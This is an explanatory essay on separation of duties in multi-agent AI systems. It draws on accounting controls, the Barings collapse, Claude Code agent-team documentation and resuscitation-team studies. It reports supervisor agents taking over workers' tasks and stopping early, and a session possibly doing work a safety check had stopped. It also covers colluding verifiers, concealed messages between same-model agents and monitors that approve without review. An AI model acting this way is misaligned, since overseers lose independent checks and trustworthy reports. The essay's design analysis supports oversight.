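# AI supervisors that do the work themselves, and the loss of separation of duties

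## Separation of duties and the roles in an AI agent system

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both carry out and approve a sensitive piece of work. Accountants apply it to payments, banks to trading, and security engineers to computer access. Companies now give such work to AI agents, often several at a time, with one agent planning or checking what the others do. In many of these systems, the planning or checking agent can also do the job itself. When it does, no independent party checks the result, even though the system's design still includes a doer and a checker.

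### A payment fix and the parties to it

Take an online shop whose payment software sometimes charges a customer twice. When the customer's connection drops, the browser resends the request, and the software treats the repeat as a new order. A coordinating agent reads the bug report and assigns the fix to a second agent, which changes the code. A third agent reviews the change. The release system deploys new code only after the reviewer records an approval.

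An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces text, the surrounding software carries out any action the text specifies, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. A tool is an action available to the model, such as opening a file, running a test or issuing a refund. The context is the text the model receives as input: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its tools. Two agents running on the same model can have quite different information about the payment fix because their contexts differ.

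The coordinating agent is the planner, which breaks the job into parts and assigns them. The agent that changes the code is the worker. A team might add a monitor, which follows the work in progress and could, for instance, stop a command before it affects live customer accounts. The reviewer is an evaluator, which judges finished work or a proposed action. A "supervisor" is any component that plans, assigns, monitors, evaluates or approves what others do, so the term covers all of these roles except the worker. A takeover happens when a supervisor carries out work it was meant to plan, monitor or judge, as when the coordinating agent receives an error message from the worker and edits the payment code itself.

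The release system is a gate, a point that work cannot pass without another party's approval. An evaluator only produces a verdict, so without a gate, the planner can read the reviewer's objections and release the code anyway.

A reviewer that finds a fault can report it or repair it. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes verifiers, which passively evaluate the validity, safety or accuracy of what other agents produce, from refiners, which modify it. (OWASP is a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security.) Suppose the reviewer notices that the new payment code remembers each order for only one minute, so that a late repeat would still produce a second charge. A verifier would send the change back with that objection, whereas a refiner would lengthen the period to a day and approve the change.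 The repair may well be right, but the refiner has then approved a line that it wrote itself and that no other party has read.

The same paper lists ways that agents can depart from these roles. In one, a verifier starts executing tasks because it has inherited permissions from elsewhere in the system. In another, a planner forces a task through despite the verifier's objections. According to the paper, the existing OWASP guide covers neither threat. The paper anticipates these threats and illustrates each in one line, but doesn't count how often they occur, so it is better evidence that the roles need names than that the failures are common.

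### Two keys and split transactions

The rule is much older than computing, but its classic statement for computer systems is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them is separation of privilege, the principle that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to an observation Roger Needham made in 1973. Once the mechanism is locked, the keys can be given to different programs, organisations or individuals, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

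Separation of privilege already covered programs as well as people. A related principle, least privilege, gives every program and user only the permissions the job needs. In the payment example, least privilege keeps the reviewer from editing code, since reviewing does not require it, while separation of privilege keeps the worker's change out of service until a second party agrees. Saltzer and Schroeder thought all eight of their principles served best as warnings that a design deserves a careful second look, since a design that violates one may still be sound.

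In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson considered whether the data in a commercial system are correct, rather than who can access them. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) summarises their argument. Clark and Wilson treat two mechanisms as central to commercial control over fraud and error. The first is the well-formed transaction, meaning that users change data only through approved procedures. The second is separation of duty. They reason that a computer record is supposed to match something outside the computer, such as a crate of goods in a warehouse, and the system cannot normally check the match directly. The organisation therefore checks it indirectly, by splitting each operation into parts and requiring a different person to carry out each part.

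Paying an invoice, for example, involves three jobs: recording that the invoice arrived, confirming that the goods came and the price is as agreed, and authorising the payment. One person with all three jobs could enter an invoice for goods that never existed and pay it, and the records would all agree. If three people share the jobs, the false invoice has to get past someone who checked whether the goods arrived. Similarly, in the payment fix, the worker's report that "repeat charges no longer occur" is only a record, and the reviewer has to check it against how the software behaves. Dividing the work protects the shop only if the reviewer has some reason to make that check.

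Clark and Wilson turned this into nine rules. The rule for separation of duty requires the system to keep a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a procedure and the particular data on which that user may run it, and to refuse everything else. The distinction between static and dynamic separation depends on naming the particular data.

Current official guidance is less detailed. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the American standards agency NIST, contains a control on separation of duties, AC-5, which a minor release in August 2025 left unchanged. In the text reproduced by STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it wants to keep apart, and to define access permissions that support the division. According to the accompanying discussion, the purpose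 is to reduce the risk of harmful activity "without collusion", so it does not extend to harm by people working together. Under the same guidance, staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit functions. In the shop, a coordinating agent that can grant itself permission to edit code should therefore not control the log that records the edit.

The discussion, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* quotes more fully, adds that violations can span several systems, so organisations should consider all of them together when they set policy. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of the danger. One agent may draft a payment instruction, a second may validate its formatting, and a third may submit validated instructions. Each permission looks harmless in a review, but together they amount to a payment authority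 that nobody granted. Kovrr sells AI governance software, but its reasoning holds up, because none of the three agents has the job of checking whether the money is owed.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, a party never holds both roles. Nash and Poland illustrate this with invoices, which only data entry clerks record and only purchasing officers verify, while only supervisors authorise payment. Anyone can audit this arrangement by reading the list of job titles.

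They also point out that offices don't run this way. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may take over the verification of a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he entered, and a supervisor never authorises payment on an invoice he verified. Dynamic separation captures this practice by letting a party hold both roles, but not for the same item. In Nash and Poland's version, a user may carry out a transaction on an item if he has authority for that type of transaction and has carried out no other transaction on that item.

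Static separation would give the agent that reviews the payment fix an account that can never change code. Dynamic separation would let two agents both write and review code, as long as neither approves its own change. Agent A could repair the double charge and agent B could review the repair, while B rewrites the refund page and A reviews that.

The dynamic rule takes more work to enforce because the system has to record who did what. Nash and Poland proposed giving each item a label with one slot for every type of transaction. When a user completes a transaction, the system writes the user's identity into the slot, and it rejects any user whose identity is already in another slot on that label. If somebody later changes the data and undermines an earlier step, the system resets that step's slot to "not yet executed" and someone has to repeat the step. Under this provision, the refiner's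 edit would cancel the approval and send the code to another reader.

They also show how a simpler check fails. Another researcher, Theodore Lee, had proposed labelling each transaction with the roles allowed to perform it. But if officers may both enter and verify invoices, the labels let one officer enter and verify the same invoice, so the check has to identify the individual. A release gate that checks only whether "a reviewer" approved the payment fix has the same flaw, because an agent with reviewing rights could approve code it wrote itself.

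Enforcing separation of duties strictly also carries a risk. Nash and Poland observe that at lunchtime the only person in the office with authority to approve an item may be the one who entered it, and that if the rules stop the work, staff will break them, for example by borrowing a colleague's password. They propose letting a second authorised person rerun the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, much as one might cross out a signature and have somebody else sign. The first person is then free to do the step that only he may do, and two people are still involved in every item.

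Separation of duties presumes that the system can tell one party from another. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal and describe it as the unit of accountability. For staff, the principal is normally a person with a password. For agents, it depends on the system's configuration. If the coordinating agent and the worker share one set of credentials, the log shows a single principal and a dynamic rule cannot keep them apart. If they have separate credentials, the rule works as written, even when the same model runs both agents. In that case, it is unclear whether the second agent's approval adds any protection.

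### Barings, 1995

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of unauthorised trading at a subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. The official inquiry's report, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), went to Parliament that July. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, gave its main findings in a statement recorded in Hansard (1995).

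Nick Leeson joined Barings' Singapore company in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for trades. He made large one-way bets, although his authorised business was arbitrage, profiting from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. Barings considered this arbitrage low-risk because each purchase on one exchange should have had a matching sale on the other. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the inquiry, controlling both trading and the back office allowed him to alter the number and details of his transactions and hide the losses in secret accounts.

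The cumulative loss had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, though the draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. By the time of the collapse the loss was £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million.

Barings lacked a settlement office that did not answer to the trader. Staff with no stake in the trades would have compared the trader's records with the exchanges' and found that they did not match. Barings' London office also sent the money to cover the losses without independently verifying the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position. The bank's internal auditors saw the problem in 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act on the advice. The outside auditor in Singapore said the controls there were satisfactory, an opinion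 that Clarke found hard to reconcile with the facts.

The inquiry found other failures at Barings besides Leeson's dual role. Reporting lines were confused, nobody accepted responsibility for his activities during 1994, and managers did not question extraordinary profits from a supposedly riskless business. The inquiry could not interview Leeson, whose solicitors said, without giving details, that its conclusions were inaccurate in various respects. So we cannot tell from this case how much of the loss a separate back office would have prevented. Still, the timing suggests that separating the two jobs soon after the internal auditors reported in August 1994 might have saved the bank. At the end of that year the group had recorded capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought that discovery at that point might not have brought the bank down.

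Leeson's employers in London learned about his trading from records he controlled. A coordinating agent that repairs the payment code and then writes the status report on the repair puts the shop's managers in a similar position. Leeson deceived his employers deliberately, but the managers would be in this position even if the agent's report were honest.

### The self-review threat

Auditors have long worried that people who review their own work may misjudge it even when they are honest. The 2025 edition of the international code of ethics for accountants, from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), describes this as the self-review threat, the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work when relying on it for a present one. An audit firm faces this threat when it values a client's property and then audits the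 accounts in which the valuation appears. Even an auditor who intends no harm has already concluded that the figure is right, and the reasons that first persuaded him still come to mind.

The definition covers work by another individual in the same firm as well as the accountant's own, so giving the audit to a colleague does not by itself remove the threat. The profession evidently concluded that a shared employer, with shared methods and a shared interest in not finding mistakes, can compromise a check even when a different person does it. This is stricter than Nash and Poland's rule for invoices, which a colleague in the same office would satisfy.

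The accountants' code also covers auditors who provide other services to their audit clients. Under a revision published by IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, a firm that does this risks taking on a management responsibility, so it must identify, evaluate and address any threat to its independence before accepting the work. A takeover by a supervising agent is similar because it usually looks like assistance. However, accounting firms make this assessment before the work begins, when declining is still easy, and an agent that edits the payment code in the middle of a task has usually passed that point.

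### What the rule assumes about people

Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that makes the assumptions behind the rule easy to see. It produced authentication codes for payment instructions between banks, and several thousand were in use. After a clerk typed in an instruction, the device required approval from one officer on a Green team and one on a Yellow team before it would generate the code. An organisation could register up to twelve officers, and each day its managers activated one or two from each team to impede collusion.

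Two approvals are better than one here because the officers are different people with separate interests. The Yellow officer gains nothing from a fraud by the Green officer and may lose a job over it. They also know different things, so one may notice an odd account number that the other would miss. Collusion is difficult too, because a dishonest officer has to find a partner, propose the fraud, risk exposure if the partner refuses, and share the money. The related NIST control on dual authorisation, as given in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, suggests rotating the duty among staff, which makes collusion harder still because the next partner may be a stranger.

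Now suppose both teams are made up of copies of one language model. The copies have the same weights (the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds) and differ only in their contexts.

Two copies of a model can still have partly separate interests. Neither has a salary or reputation of its own to protect, and both have whatever tendencies training produced, but the shop can tell one to finish the payment fix and the other to look for faults in it. How far their interests differ probably depends on what each copy is rewarded for. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a verifier that always accepts an executor's output because both benefit from a high rate of completed tasks. They present this as a scenario to guard against and give no measurements, but a shop can easily create it by accident if it scores its whole agent team on the number of bugs closed.

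The worker and a reviewing copy of the same model also have partly separate knowledge. A copy with a fresh context has not read the worker's reasoning and has no earlier answer to defend, but it shares what the worker learned in training. If the model learned something false about how the payment provider handles repeated requests, the worker will make a mistake that the reviewer is likely to approve because it shares the same error.

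Of the protections that separation of duties offers, the difficulty of colluding weakens most when the agents are copies of the same model. Two copies given the same text may reach the same bad conclusion without communicating, so there is no proposal to overhear and no partner who might refuse. Replacing one copy with another, the equivalent of rotating officers, doesn't help because the new copy has the same inclinations. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt raise the more unusual possibility that agents built on the same openly available weights carry a hidden ability to pass each other concealed messages. That would require a deliberately altered model, whereas shared inclinations are enough for two ordinary copies to make the same bad decision.

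The separation of the keys does carry over intact. The system's permissions determine whether the worker's account can release code, no matter which model is running. But this protects unevenly against Saltzer and Schroeder's three kinds of failure. An accident in the worker's session, such as a command run in the wrong folder, still has to get past a second account. A deception, such as a false instruction planted in the bug report, may mislead both copies of the model if both read the report. A breach of trust that stems from training is present in both copies from the start.

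Another of the eight design principles in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", least common mechanism, is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. This is partly because a shared mechanism has to be certified to the satisfaction of every user, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or two. The paper had shared variables and operating-system procedures in view, but a model that both writes the payment fix and reviews it is a shared mechanism too.

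## How a supervising component comes to do the work

Permissions can stop a supervisor from doing its workers' job, but only if someone sets them up that way. Claude Code, the main documented case, does not set them up that way by default. It is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic in which the AI model Claude reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Users can switch on an experimental feature that lets several Claude sessions work together as an "agent team". Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, acknowledges that the supervising session sometimes does the work itself, and describes an approval step at which no one reviews anything.

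### A lead that does not wait

In an agent team, one session, the lead, splits up the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other sessions, the teammates, carry out the parts. For the payment fix, the lead might read the bug report, then assign the code change to one teammate and the tests to another. The lead and the teammates are all full Claude Code sessions, so unless the user restricts the lead, it can edit any file that a teammate could.

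The lead also has little to do while the teammates work. Their messages arrive automatically, so it doesn't need to keep asking for progress and is free to start on the job itself. According to Anthropic, "sometimes the lead starts implementing tasks itself instead of waiting for teammates." Anthropic suggests that the user type a message telling the lead to wait, which helps only if the user is watching.

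When a teammate changes the payment code, the lead at least receives the teammate's final report before combining the results, but the lead's own changes don't get this second look. Claude Code also lets users attach hooks, scripts that run at set moments and can send work back. One kind runs when a teammate is about to go idle, so it never applies to the lead's own work. Another runs when an agent marks a task complete, so it misses any edit the lead makes without a task on the list.

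The main session remains the lead for as long as it lasts, even after doing the work itself, and the user cannot promote a teammate to replace it. A lead that has rewritten the payment code therefore still judges whether the team has finished. Anthropic warns that the lead sometimes stops before all the tasks are complete, so it could declare its own repair done while the teammate writing the tests is still working.

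Anthropic doesn't explain why leads behave this way. One likely reason is that doing the job alone is often sensible. The guide recommends a single session for routine tasks, sequential work and edits to the same file, because a team costs more and takes effort to coordinate. The lead has to judge which kind of job it has, and may judge wrongly.

Agno, a Python framework for building agent teams, offers the same behaviour as an ordinary option. Agno's *Delegation* describes a team leader that can answer a request directly, use its own tools or delegate to members. In the default mode, the leader picks members, writes their tasks and combines their outputs. Agno recommends this mode to developers who want quality control over the final result. That control comes from the leader reading the members' work, so when the leader answers directly, its answer goes to the user unchecked.

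### Delegate mode

Claude Code used to have a setting that blocked this kind of takeover. *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a guide by Claude Fast, which sells an add-on kit for Claude Code, describes a "delegate mode" that users could select after starting a team. It limited the lead to starting, messaging and shutting down teammates and managing the task list, so the lead could not edit code. Claude Fast recommended the mode especially for larger teams and reported that it noticeably reduced wasted effort by the lead, but gave no figures.

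Delegate mode is slightly older than the public launch of agent teams. A third-party Claude toolkit added the mode on 12 January 2026 to match Anthropic's own command-line program, according to the toolkit's documentation on HexDocs (2026). The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) described agent teams as a new feature on 5 February, in a post titled *Claude Code Swarms*. That month, Context Studios' *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026) warned of a bug in which teammates inherited restrictions meant only for the lead and could no longer read files or write code. Claude Code still starts teammates in the lead's permission mode, with one exception, and users can change an individual teammate's mode only after it has started.

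Delegate mode now appears to be gone. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, none of which restricts a lead agent to coordination, and the guide to agent teams doesn't mention delegate mode either. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the removal, so its date and reason are unclear.

According to HexDocs, the third-party toolkit's developers later renamed "delegate" to "auto", again to match Anthropic's program. But the present auto mode does a different job from delegate mode. A second model, called the classifier, reviews Claude's actions in place of the user, and the lead can edit code. Users can still write rules that block particular tools, but the only remedy in Anthropic's guide for a lead that starts doing its teammates' work is the typed request to wait.

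### A worker that fails or stalls

A lead has a better reason to step in when a worker fails partway through a task. Suppose the teammate fixing the payment code has edited two of the three files it needs to change when its session fails with a connection error. Claude Code notifies the lead and includes the error text.

Claude Code also has subagents, lighter helpers that work within one session and report back to it. Subagents that stalled in the middle of a response could once hang silently. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), they fail with a clear error after ten minutes. The error makes the failure easier to notice and gives the main session a definite point at which it may take over the job.

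Anthropic advises users to give a stopped teammate more instructions or start a replacement. Both options keep the worker and the supervisor separate. The lead could often finish sooner by editing the third file itself, but it has its own context and has not seen the teammate's reasoning. It would complete the change from the messages it had received and the files as the teammate left them, then report on the result.

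A lead that takes over at this point skips the review of the finished change, and may also fail to ask why the teammate failed. If the teammate stopped because a test kept failing, the test may have been right and the approach wrong, and a lead that continues with the same approach ignores that warning. Agno's related advice to developers is to inspect errors and members' responses instead of assuming that a partial result is complete.

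Anthropic (2026) addressed one version of this problem in a release on 6 November, which changed the message that Claude receives after safeguards stop a subagent. The message now directs Claude to retry with a narrower prompt or to tell the user, "instead of doing the work itself". The safeguards are presumably the safety checks that halt requests Anthropic considers risky. If so, a main session that took over would not only leave the work unreviewed but also carry out work that a safety check had just stopped.

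Anthropic didn't say in the release note whether main sessions had been doing this or how often, but it would have had little reason to change the message unless it had seen the behaviour or expected it. The new message is only guidance, so a session that ignores it may still be able to do the work.

### A reviewer that makes the repair

The reviewer did the worker's job when it edited one line to extend the payment code's memory from one minute to a day, then approved its own change. A reviewer is most likely to do this when a fault is so small that fixing it takes less effort than describing it.

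A reviewer can repair the work it reviews even when no one has asked it to. In an example from Anthropic's guide to agent teams, three teammates review a proposed code change, one for security, one for performance and one for test coverage. Only the prompt's instruction to review the change and report findings directs them to report instead of repair. The example doesn't limit their tools, and the teammates start in the lead's permission mode, so if the lead can edit files without asking, the reviewers probably can too. According to the guide, users can also define a reusable reviewer role with a fixed list of tools, and a reviewer without editing tools would have to send the work back.

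Sending work back also gives the original worker a chance to object. The teammate that wrote the payment fix may have had a reason for the one-minute limit, such as a restriction from the payment provider, and could explain it if the reviewer returned the change with a comment. If the reviewer makes the edit and approves it, the teammate may never find out.

### One loop that plans, acts and judges

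Often no one separated the roles to begin with, so there is no moment of takeover. A single agent receives the bug report, plans the fix, edits the code, runs whatever tests it chooses and reports that the problem is solved. A Claude Code session works this way when it has no team or subagents.

The same loop can exist inside something that looks like a team. In Agno's "tasks" mode, the leader breaks a goal into tasks, executes them and marks the goal complete. Agno's example team has a research agent and a writing agent, and the leader may give them most of the work, but it decides when the work is good enough. The run otherwise ends only when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, which the example sets at six. This limit does not check quality, so a report full of errors passes if the leader marks it complete.

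This arrangement can be risky when the cause of a fault is unclear. According to Anthropic, a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking, and its later investigation leans towards any theory it has already explored. Anthropic recommends using several teammates who try to disprove one another's explanations. It gives no measurements, but the payment fix shows how the problem could arise. An agent might correctly find that dropped connections cause double charges, then write a repair and a test for dropped connections. If other customers are being charged twice because they click the button twice, the test will still pass and the agent will report success. A separate tester working from customers' complaints would be more likely to find the second cause.

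### Approval without review

A supervisor can also fail to check work that it leaves to others. In Claude Code, a teammate that starts while the lead is in plan mode can read files but not edit them until it has prepared a plan and asked the lead to approve it. According to Anthropic, the software grants this request at once, "without the lead reviewing it", and the teammate begins the work. Someone who looked only at the sequence of steps would see a plan, a request and an approval, just as if the lead had read the plan.

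The lead seems to have once made a real decision at this step. Claude Fast describes a version in which the lead read each plan and either approved it or returned it with comments, and the teammate then revised and resubmitted it. Users could give the lead criteria, such as approving only plans that included tests. Anthropic's guide presents automatic approval as intentional, calling it "the designed exception" to the rule that teammates' permission requests go to the user.

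The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the session's permission checks. In manual mode, the user approves most of these actions, while in auto mode the classifier checks them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A plan to have the payment software remember each order for one minute falls outside what the classifier is meant to block, even though it would leave some customers paying twice. If the user has switched off permission checks for the lead, they are off for the teammates too, and the plan may reach the code unexamined.

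Human approval can also become a formality. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, the company arranged a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

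The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the results in support of its decision to make auto mode the default. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for developers protecting their own systems. The change within sessions is harder to dismiss, because testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, most likely because repeated approval had become a habit.

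People look harder at plans, and in Anthropic's usage data they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections may have been requests for small changes, and the figure doesn't cover plans that teammates send to a lead. Still, it suggests that readers often object to something in a plan, which makes plan approval an odd step to automate.

### How often takeovers happen

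No one appears to have measured how often supervisors take over their workers' tasks. Anthropic says only that it happens "sometimes", and the guides that recommend delegate mode rely on their authors' experience. Anthropic's 2026 figures on permission prompts cover people who approve without reviewing, not agents that do work they were meant to supervise.

The closest research is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025). They examined traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. A trace is the complete record of what the agents in a team wrote and did. Human experts first analysed about 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces.

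One of the 14 types is disobeying a role specification, which includes an agent acting as if it had another agent's role. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes acted as the chief executive and made final decisions alone. This type accounted for 1.5% of the failures. Problems with checking were much more common. Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of the failures, and incorrect verification another 9.1%. A further 6.2% came from agents ending the work too early, as Claude Code's lead can.

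These percentages are shares of all failures found, so they don't mean that 1.5% of runs involved a role violation. The traces also come from models that are well out of date, and newer models may keep to their roles better or worse.

A larger difficulty is that many takeovers would not count as role violations. Agno lets a leader answer directly, and a Claude Code lead that edits a file usually has no instruction against doing so. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence of how often supervisors do the work themselves. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the agent assigned to each task with the agent that made the changes, whether or not the rules allowed the takeover.

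## What oversight is lost when the supervisor acts

When a coordinating agent takes over a worker's job, the team loses the check on that work. The coordinator also stops doing some of the other things it did for the team when it starts editing files.

### The payment fix, run twice

Suppose the shop's manager asks the coordinating agent to stop the double charges but still let customers buy the same item twice on purpose. Meanwhile, a second worker is rewriting the refund page, which uses the same order records.

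In the first run, every agent keeps to its role. The coordinator writes an assignment for the payment worker and sends it with the manager's request. The worker notices that the assignment leaves out deliberate repeat purchases and asks about them. The coordinator corrects the assignment, and the worker gives each checkout its own number so that the software can tell a resent request from a new order. Meanwhile, the refund worker proposes changing the format of the order records. The coordinator realises that this would break the payment fix and tells the refund worker to wait. The payment worker hands in the change with a note of what it did and tested, and the coordinator compares it with the manager's request. The reviewer then reads the code and approves it for release.

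In the second run, the payment worker's first attempt fails a test and the coordinator takes over. It works from its own assignment, which still leaves out deliberate repeat purchases, and writes code that rejects any order identical to one from the past day. The refund worker's proposal arrives while the coordinator is busy with the failing test, and the coordinator tells the worker to go ahead. The coordinator then correctly reports that the double charges have stopped.

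| Function | Roles intact | Coordinator writes the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gate before release | The coordinator compares the change with the request, then the reviewer approves it | Only the reviewer's approval remains, and not even that if the coordinator can record approvals |
| Second reading of the instructions | The worker finds the missing condition | The coordinator repeats its own oversight |
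| Attention to other workers | The coordinator spots the clash with the refund page | The coordinator misses the clash |
| Written handoff | The log holds an assignment, a question, an answer and a report | The log holds a series of edits and the coordinator's summary |
| Someone to escalate to | A worker with a doubt can take it to the coordinator | A worker that doubts the coordinator's code has to complain to its author |
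| Clear responsibility | The worker answers for the code and the coordinator for the assignment | The task list may still name the worker, which did not write the final code |

A reviewer who reads only the code might not catch the mistake in the second run, because the code does what the coordinator meant it to do. The mistake is visible only when the code is compared with the manager's original request.

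### Losses that skill does not make up

A shop may well run its coordinator on a stronger model than its workers. The coordinator would then probably write better code than the workers, and a more careful coordinator might have avoided both mistakes in the second run. Skill makes up for some of the losses in the table much better than for others.

The coordinator's skill helps most with the gate, because a skilled coordinator makes fewer errors for a check to catch. The errors it does make still go through, and a second party would have caught fewer of them if it tends to make the same ones.

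Skill helps less with reading the instructions, because some instructions have two reasonable meanings. "Repeat order" could mean an order that the browser sent twice or a new order from a returning customer. Even a very good reader may settle on one meaning without noticing the other. If a second reader settles on the other meaning, their disagreement reveals the ambiguity.

The handoff, the escalation route and the division of responsibility hardly depend on the coordinator's skill. The coordinator wrote an assignment because another party needed one, and greater skill gives a coordinator working alone no more reason to write it. Escalation may even get harder as the coordinator improves, because a worker that is usually wrong when it disagrees has less reason to raise its next disagreement.

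The remaining problem is attention. A skilled coordinator finishes the repair sooner, so it neglects the other workers for less time, but it is still doing two jobs at once. Researchers have studied how much this matters in human teams.

### Resuscitation leaders

A hospital team treating a cardiac arrest normally has a leader, who can direct the others or join in with the chest compressions, ventilation and drugs. *Importance of leadership in cardiac arrest situations* (Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1999 observational study by Cooper and Wakelam, based on video recordings of 20 real resuscitation attempts. Cooper and Wakelam rated each leader's leadership behaviour on a ten-item questionnaire, and separately measured how well the team worked together and how well it performed the resuscitation. Leaders who gave their teams more structure, for instance by assigning tasks,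 had teams that cooperated and performed better. Leaders who took a hands-on part led less effectively, and their teams were less coordinated and performed worse. Cooper and Wakelam concluded that a leader should be like a lighthouse, guiding the team from a distance and joining in only occasionally, when someone needs help.

International guidelines adopted this advice, but the study is weak evidence for it. No one assigned the leaders to stand back or join in, so some may have joined in because their teams were already struggling. One of the ten questionnaire items also rated whether the leader remained "hands off", so hands-on leaders scored lower on leadership by definition. This doesn't explain why their teams performed worse, because performance was measured separately. *Human factors in resuscitation* (2010), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, notes that the study also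 left out short resuscitations, but still takes the result to mean that leading is a separate task that requires its own effort.

Kern, Tschan and colleagues (2023) tested the advice in a randomised experiment, *Effects of team leaders' position in cardiopulmonary resuscitation teams on leadership behavior*. Forty teams of three or four doctors treated a mannequin in simulated cardiac arrest in two four-minute sessions. In one session, the leader had to stand clear of the patient and touch nothing. In the other, the leader stood at the patient's head and did whatever tasks came up there.

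Leaders who stood clear made 28 leadership statements on average, against 23 for leaders at the head, and the extra statements were mostly about assigning tasks and planning ahead. But their teams did not treat the patient any better. Teams kept up treatment for 182 of the 240 seconds with a hands-off leader and for 180 seconds with a leader at the head. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 7 seconds worse to 10 seconds better with a hands-off leader, which makes a large effect unlikely. The teams also did not differ in how many errors they detected, but they detected only about one error for every two sessions, too few to tell much about whether the leader's position affects error detection.

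The other doctors seem to have made up for the busy leaders, since the whole team made about the same number of leadership statements in both conditions, 48 and 47. Experienced doctors know what to do in the first four minutes of a cardiac arrest, so they need little direction. Kern and colleagues suggest that it may matter more for the leader to stand back later, when the team has to take a history and choose between treatments. An agent team could compensate in the same way only if its workers could see one another's work and had permission to redirect it.

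Two smaller simulator studies also found no significant difference, but neither adds much. Saiboon, Apoo and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the position of resuscitation team leader with simulation (IMPORTS)*, compared 34 leaders standing at the head of the bed and at the foot. Trained assistants did the hands-on work in both positions, so the study tested only where the leader stood. Loganathan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Visual Attention in Teams with or without Dedicated Team Leaders*, came closer to the case of a supervisor that does the work itself. They used eye-tracking glasses to compare a trainee who managed a newborn's airway while leading the team with the same trainee managing only the airway under a separate leader. But they had just three teams, and the teams without a separate leader were also one person short. All three teams said they preferred having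 a separate leader.

The best evidence on human leaders is that those who do hands-on work give less direction. Only the oldest and least controlled study found that their teams also do worse.

The hospital studies are also relevant to supervisors who know more than their teams. In Kern and colleagues' trial, leaders made about 90% of the statements that led teams away from the treatment guidelines, wherever they stood, and team members carried out more than 90% of the leadership statements they heard. Teams therefore tend to repeat a leader's mistake unless someone objects. Hunziker and colleagues report that senior doctors who arrived partway through a simulated crisis helped most by asking questions that drew the junior leader's attention to possible problems, and helped less by taking over. For the payment fix, this suggests that a stronger coordinator might do better to ask the worker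 why the test failed than to rewrite the code.

### Why incident commanders leave the system alone

Engineers who run large computer services have adopted a stricter division of work from firefighters, who developed the Incident Command System in 1968 to manage wildfires. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter in the company's book on site reliability engineering, states that only the operations team should modify the system during an incident. The incident commander assigns roles, tracks the overall situation and maintains a shared document on the state of the incident.

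The chapter explains the reasons with an invented outage. Mary, the engineer on call, is searching the logs for the cause while one data centre after another fails. She is too busy to coordinate anyone or to answer the executives asking what is happening. Without Mary's knowledge, another engineer has called Malcolm, who thinks one simple change could help. He makes it without telling her, and the remaining servers restart and fail.

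In the second version, Mary asks a colleague, Sabrina, to take command and continues the repair herself. Sabrina writes down what Mary has tried, keeps the executives informed, and tells the engineers who join to put Mary's tasks first and keep her informed of anything else they do.

Having one group make all the changes keeps the commander's attention free and also ensures that the group knows what has changed. If Sabrina adjusted a server while Mary was testing it, Mary couldn't tell whether her own change had worked. The same problem applies to agents, no matter how well they divide their attention. A coordinator that edits the payment code while the worker is testing it can make the worker's results meaningless.

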